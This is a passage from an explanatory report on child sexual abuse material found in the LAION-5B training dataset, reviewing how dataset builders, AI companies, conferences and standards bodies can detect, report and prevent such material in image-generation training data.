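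The Stanford audit could serve as evidence here, since early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B. But the word "known" poses a difficulty, because the company was releasing those versions in 2022 and the audit came out in December 2023. The plaintiffs would also have to connect the abuse images in the dataset to their own injury. Someone altered ordinary photographs of them with an app that, they say, relied on Stability AI's models. A model trained only on lawful pictures of adults and children might have been able to do the same.

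## What dataset maintainers can do differently

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology, published the Safety by Design principles, which ask AI developers to keep CSAM out of their training data, test their models before release and respond to misuse afterwards. Thorn lists ten companies that committed at launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later.

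The commitments are voluntary, and Meta (2024) promised to apply the principles "as appropriate". In October 2025, the eleven committed companies did not include LAION, which published LAION-5B, or Hugging Face, which hosted it, although Hugging Face had helped write the detailed guidance.

### Cleaning the data before release

Thorn's detailed guidance, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), starts by advising builders to leave out websites known for spreading CSAM. Builders can identify these sites with a list of web addresses that the IWF maintains. Excluding them takes few resources because the software never downloads the pictures. But some of the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social networks, which few builders would block.

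The guidance then recommends that builders check the remaining data with hash lists and classifiers, and report what they find. LAION gave similar advice about hash lists in 2024. But companies have told Thorn that they lack technology to detect CSAM at scale, and hobbyists find it even harder to get.

LAION suggests mixing the hashes of child abuse images with a vast number of irrelevant hashes, so that the combined list could be shared more freely. A dataset builder could delete every match without learning which ones were abuse images. For the same reason, the builder couldn't report the abuse images, so the originals would stay online.

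*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, October 2025) compiles what the committed companies reported about their first year. Thorn did not check the answers. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own reports, while Civitai and Invoke said they had no training data to clean.

| Company | What it reported about its training data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It was setting up hash matching and had begun to filter explicit images out of crawled data |
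| Google | It uses hash matching and classifiers, and in 2025 found some CSAM and reported it to NCMEC |
| Meta | It filters everything except data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from platforms with their own screening |
| Metaphysic | Film studios supply the data, people review every item, and they have found no CSAM |
| Mistral AI | Its classifiers remove all nudity, and it excludes certain websites |
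| OpenAI | It takes steps to remove CSAM, with no further details |

Thorn's first-year review, *Safety by Design* (2025), recommends tools made specifically for CSAM. Mistral AI reported auditing 100 per cent of its datasets for CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this figure refers to its nudity filter. A nudity filter can miss abuse images because they often have low production quality and because exploitative pictures of children don't always show nudity.

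Mistral removes nudity without examining it further, to limit what its staff have to see. This helps protect them, since viewing abuse material can cause lasting trauma. But a company that discards abuse images along with lawful nudes doesn't learn that it had them, so it can't report them to anyone who could get them taken down.

Meta's exception for screened platforms is also risky. To decide which platforms qualify, Meta considers whether a platform's terms prohibit CSAM and whether the platform publicly says that it looks for and removes it. The Stanford audit found known abuse images even on large platforms that scan uploads. Hash-checking data from these platforms too would catch much of the known material they miss.

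### Keeping children and sexual content apart

In the detailed guidance, Thorn asks only developers who release their models openly to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, and only as a best effort.

Among the companies that described their training data to Thorn, only Metaphysic reported separating sexual content from images of children. It says its detector for sexual content is around 95 per cent accurate and its age-estimation tools generally perform worse. In its review of the first year, Thorn concludes that more companies need a plan for the risk that a model combines the two kinds of image.

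A dataset maintainer can avoid training a model on both explicit images and images of children by removing either kind. Removing the explicit images probably discards much less data. LAION removed about 3 per cent of its dataset as explicit to make the research-safe version, while the filter for images of children that Creţu and colleagues tested removed about 27 per cent of a different dataset. If the trained model can be downloaded, further training can undo the effect of either filter.

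### Publishing scores and recording exclusions

Birhane and colleagues want dataset builders to publish raw scores and describe what each possible threshold would remove. Builders have already computed the scores, so publishing them takes little work, but someone has to examine samples of the removed material to describe it.

An accuracy figure is a poor substitute for a description of what a filter removes. Schuhmann and colleagues report that LAION's first nudity classifier caught 96.45 per cent of the explicit pictures in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96 per cent of the harmless ones. The English part of LAION-5B has roughly 67 million explicit pictures and 2.25 billion others. At those rates, the classifier would have removed about 65 million explicit pictures and 179 million harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the removed pictures would have been harmless. Users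 couldn't have told from the test results whether these were mainly beach photos or medical images. LAION later switched to a different classifier.

LAION documented very little about what it left out. In the datasheet, LAION says that it did no preprocessing, and then that it removed certain images for safety. It doesn't say how many, and it did not save the raw data, so outsiders can't check what the filter removed.

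Builders can't keep abuse images to document them, but they could record how many files each filter removed and privately keep those files' hashes. An organisation such as C3P could then compare its hashes of known abuse images with those of the removed and remaining files. If it found 300 matches among the removed files and 100 among the remaining ones, the filter would have caught 75 per cent of the known material.

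### LAION-5B's datasheet and its actual use

LAION wrote in its datasheet that "under no circumstance should any models be put into production" using the dataset as it was, because this was "neither safe nor responsible". It also ruled out military and surveillance uses and any use for making decisions about people.

These limits had little effect. Stability AI and Hugging Face had sponsored LAION-5B, and Stability AI also supported Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model trained on parts of the dataset. One research group had already used LAION data for software that analyses faces. The datasheet lists this project as an example of how people could misuse the dataset to identify individuals.

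LAION also weakened its own advice. It released the list under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone use it commercially if they give credit. The datasheet warned users not to rely on LAION's safety tags to create a "production-ready" subset. But elsewhere in the same appendix, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that the tags gave confidence that training a generative model on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images".

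A datasheet can warn careful users, but it can't stop others from ignoring the warning. A research-only licence would at least give the maintainer legal grounds to object to commercial use, although a small nonprofit might not be able to afford a lawsuit. The licence would also exclude companies that wanted the data for legitimate safety work. For Re-LAION-5B, LAION added a download form but again allowed commercial use.

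Scientific conferences could provide another check. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted the LAION-5B paper and gave it a best-paper award. According to Gupta, reviewers raised severe ethical concerns about copyrighted and harmful material. The ethics reviewers still recommended acceptance, after noting that the dataset would otherwise be shared elsewhere. In the datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues report only that the ethics review found "no serious ethical issues".

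The University of Washington also told the team that it didn't need approval from an ethics board, because the data was public and the project didn't intervene with people. This is a standard reason for exempting research from review, but it doesn't protect a child whose photograph ends up in a dataset. Gupta argues that leading conferences should set stricter standards. NeurIPS couldn't have prevented LAION from releasing the dataset, but it could have required a check against hash lists before accepting the paper.

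### Reports and warnings after release

The LAION-5B datasheet lists an email address and a form for asking LAION to remove links. LAION planned no other updates to the dataset. These requests help only if somebody handles them quickly, but the 2022 report about a suspicious entry on Hugging Face went unanswered for seven months. Maintainers could publish a maximum response time and report suspected CSAM directly to a hotline that can lawfully view it.

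Thorn asks developers who find abuse material in someone else's dataset to tell its curators, and suggests adopting the rules computer security researchers use for sharing known problems. LAION made a similar demand after hearing about the Stanford audit from the press. Prabhu and Birhane had already worked this way with ImageNet's curators in 2020.

A private report needs a deadline, because a maintainer could otherwise ignore it indefinitely. The deadline for abuse images should be short, since people keep downloading the dataset in the meantime. LAION took its datasets offline within about a day, so a week would be enough for most maintainers to do the same.

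The maintainer then has to remove the links without revealing which ones led to illegal material. LAION did this by removing millions of other links at the same time. Warning people who already have a copy is harder. In 2023 LAION could only post a public notice, but its new download form collects affiliations or contact details, so it could now write to users directly. This wouldn't reach people who got their copy from someone else.

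Maintainers can also search hosting sites for old copies of their datasets. Thorn found and reported what appeared to be one on Hugging Face, which eventually disabled access to it. Gupta wants every organisation that works with generative AI to search its own servers for affected datasets and for models trained on them.

### Retiring models

Thorn recommends that hosting platforms remove models trained on CSAM and restore them only after their developers rebuild them without it. It argues that abuse images affect a model's weights, and therefore everything the model produces, even when the output is harmless. This argument is ethical and applies whether or not the abuse images made the models more dangerous.

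Retiring a model is expensive for developers who have to retrain it, and platforms earn money by hosting popular models. Companies also told Thorn that they often don't know which models are affected. Dataset maintainers can help by keeping a public list of the models trained on each version of their data. LAION already had a page listing publications and systems that used its datasets, but a useful list would have to distinguish models trained on the original LAION-5B from those trained on the cleaned version.

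Thorn doesn't expect better practice by the original developers to be enough. It thinks careful data cleaning by the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had been equally careful.

Runway, which released that model, now says its approach to child safety "closely aligns" with Thorn's principles (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*).

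### From commitments to standards

Thorn thinks voluntary commitments won't be enough, because some organisations will never make them, others will break them, and others will act too slowly. So it has tried to turn its guidance into technical standards that outside auditors could use to check compliance.

In 2024, Thorn led the creation of a working group at the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, to write a recommended practice for child safety in generative AI. According to Thorn's review of the first year, the group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a formal ballot.

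Thorn also wrote a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from AI. Thorn (2025) announced it on 17 December 2025 and says it covers a model's whole life, from training to hosting. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that the protocol is for developers and for platforms that make models available. Somebody who publishes only a dataset could follow it but isn't its main audience. AISI also acknowledges that reliably detecting CSAM in training data is an unsolved technical problem.

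The government was asked in Parliament whether it would make the protocol mandatory for all AI developers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister Kanishka Narayan replied on 15 January by referring to the existing ban on abuse material and to duties under the Online Safety Act.

### Who pays for an audit

According to Birhane and colleagues, assembling a large dataset takes less money, time and effort than auditing and cleaning it. They add that wealthy companies and institutions assemble most of these datasets, while critical scholars with few resources are left to check them. In their own audit, they noticed that a large number of the images in LAION's data were screenshots, but they couldn't afford the downloads and image-analysis services needed to estimate how many.

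Whether an audit takes more resources than assembling the dataset depends on the kind of audit. LAION's team used 32 high-end graphics processors for a week just to compute a new set of embeddings. Once the hashes exist, an exact hash check takes far fewer resources than this, while having people look at every picture would take far more.

Dataset builders can check files most cheaply during collection, which is a good reason to expect them to pay for the basic checks.

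Dataset maintainers shouldn't be the only ones to check their data. Birhane and colleagues point out that audits by a dataset's own builders are less credible than independent ones. They want regulators, funding bodies and the research community to provide computing power for independent auditors.

Thorn proposes that large institutions jointly release cleaned datasets after an independent audit. Small developers could then use these instead of each cleaning their own data. This could save a lot, but an error in a shared dataset would reach everyone who used it.

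### Should anyone release datasets this large?

80 Million Tiny Images was permanently withdrawn in 2020 because its builders couldn't check it thoroughly enough. LAION-5B is about 74 times as large. By the same reasoning, nobody should release a web-scale dataset, because no builder can guarantee what is in it.

Gupta takes a slightly less restrictive view. He thinks datasets larger than LAION-5B almost certainly contain CSAM, and he wants a standard curation process with checks that others can verify and strict liability for unvetted releases.

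Maintainers have good reason to withhold a dataset until someone has at least run a hash check on it. They can't recall illegal links or images once people have downloaded them, whereas a company that keeps its data private can delete a file from every copy it controls.

Banning public datasets wouldn't stop companies from collecting data privately, as OpenAI did for CLIP. Companies could keep training on data that outsiders could no longer search. LAION published its datasets mainly to help researchers reproduce one another's experiments, which a ban would also make harder.

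Birhane and colleagues, who are among LAION's sharpest critics, support open access because they consider it essential for audits like theirs, and they regret that more and more organisations refuse it. LAION goes further and claims that openness is also the safest approach, but that relies too much on volunteers, most of whom have no lawful way to look for CSAM.

As a reasonable compromise, maintainers could match large datasets against several hash lists and remove explicit pictures before release, then give access only to identified users. Auditors could still inspect the data, and fewer people would receive any material the checks missed. Some abuse images would probably remain, as they do in private datasets, so supporters of a complete ban could still object.

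For datasets that stay private, Gupta suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to prove to an auditor that it had not trained a model on any image from a list of known CSAM, while keeping its training data secret. The proof would cover only the images on the list. Gupta calls the technique "a promising start".
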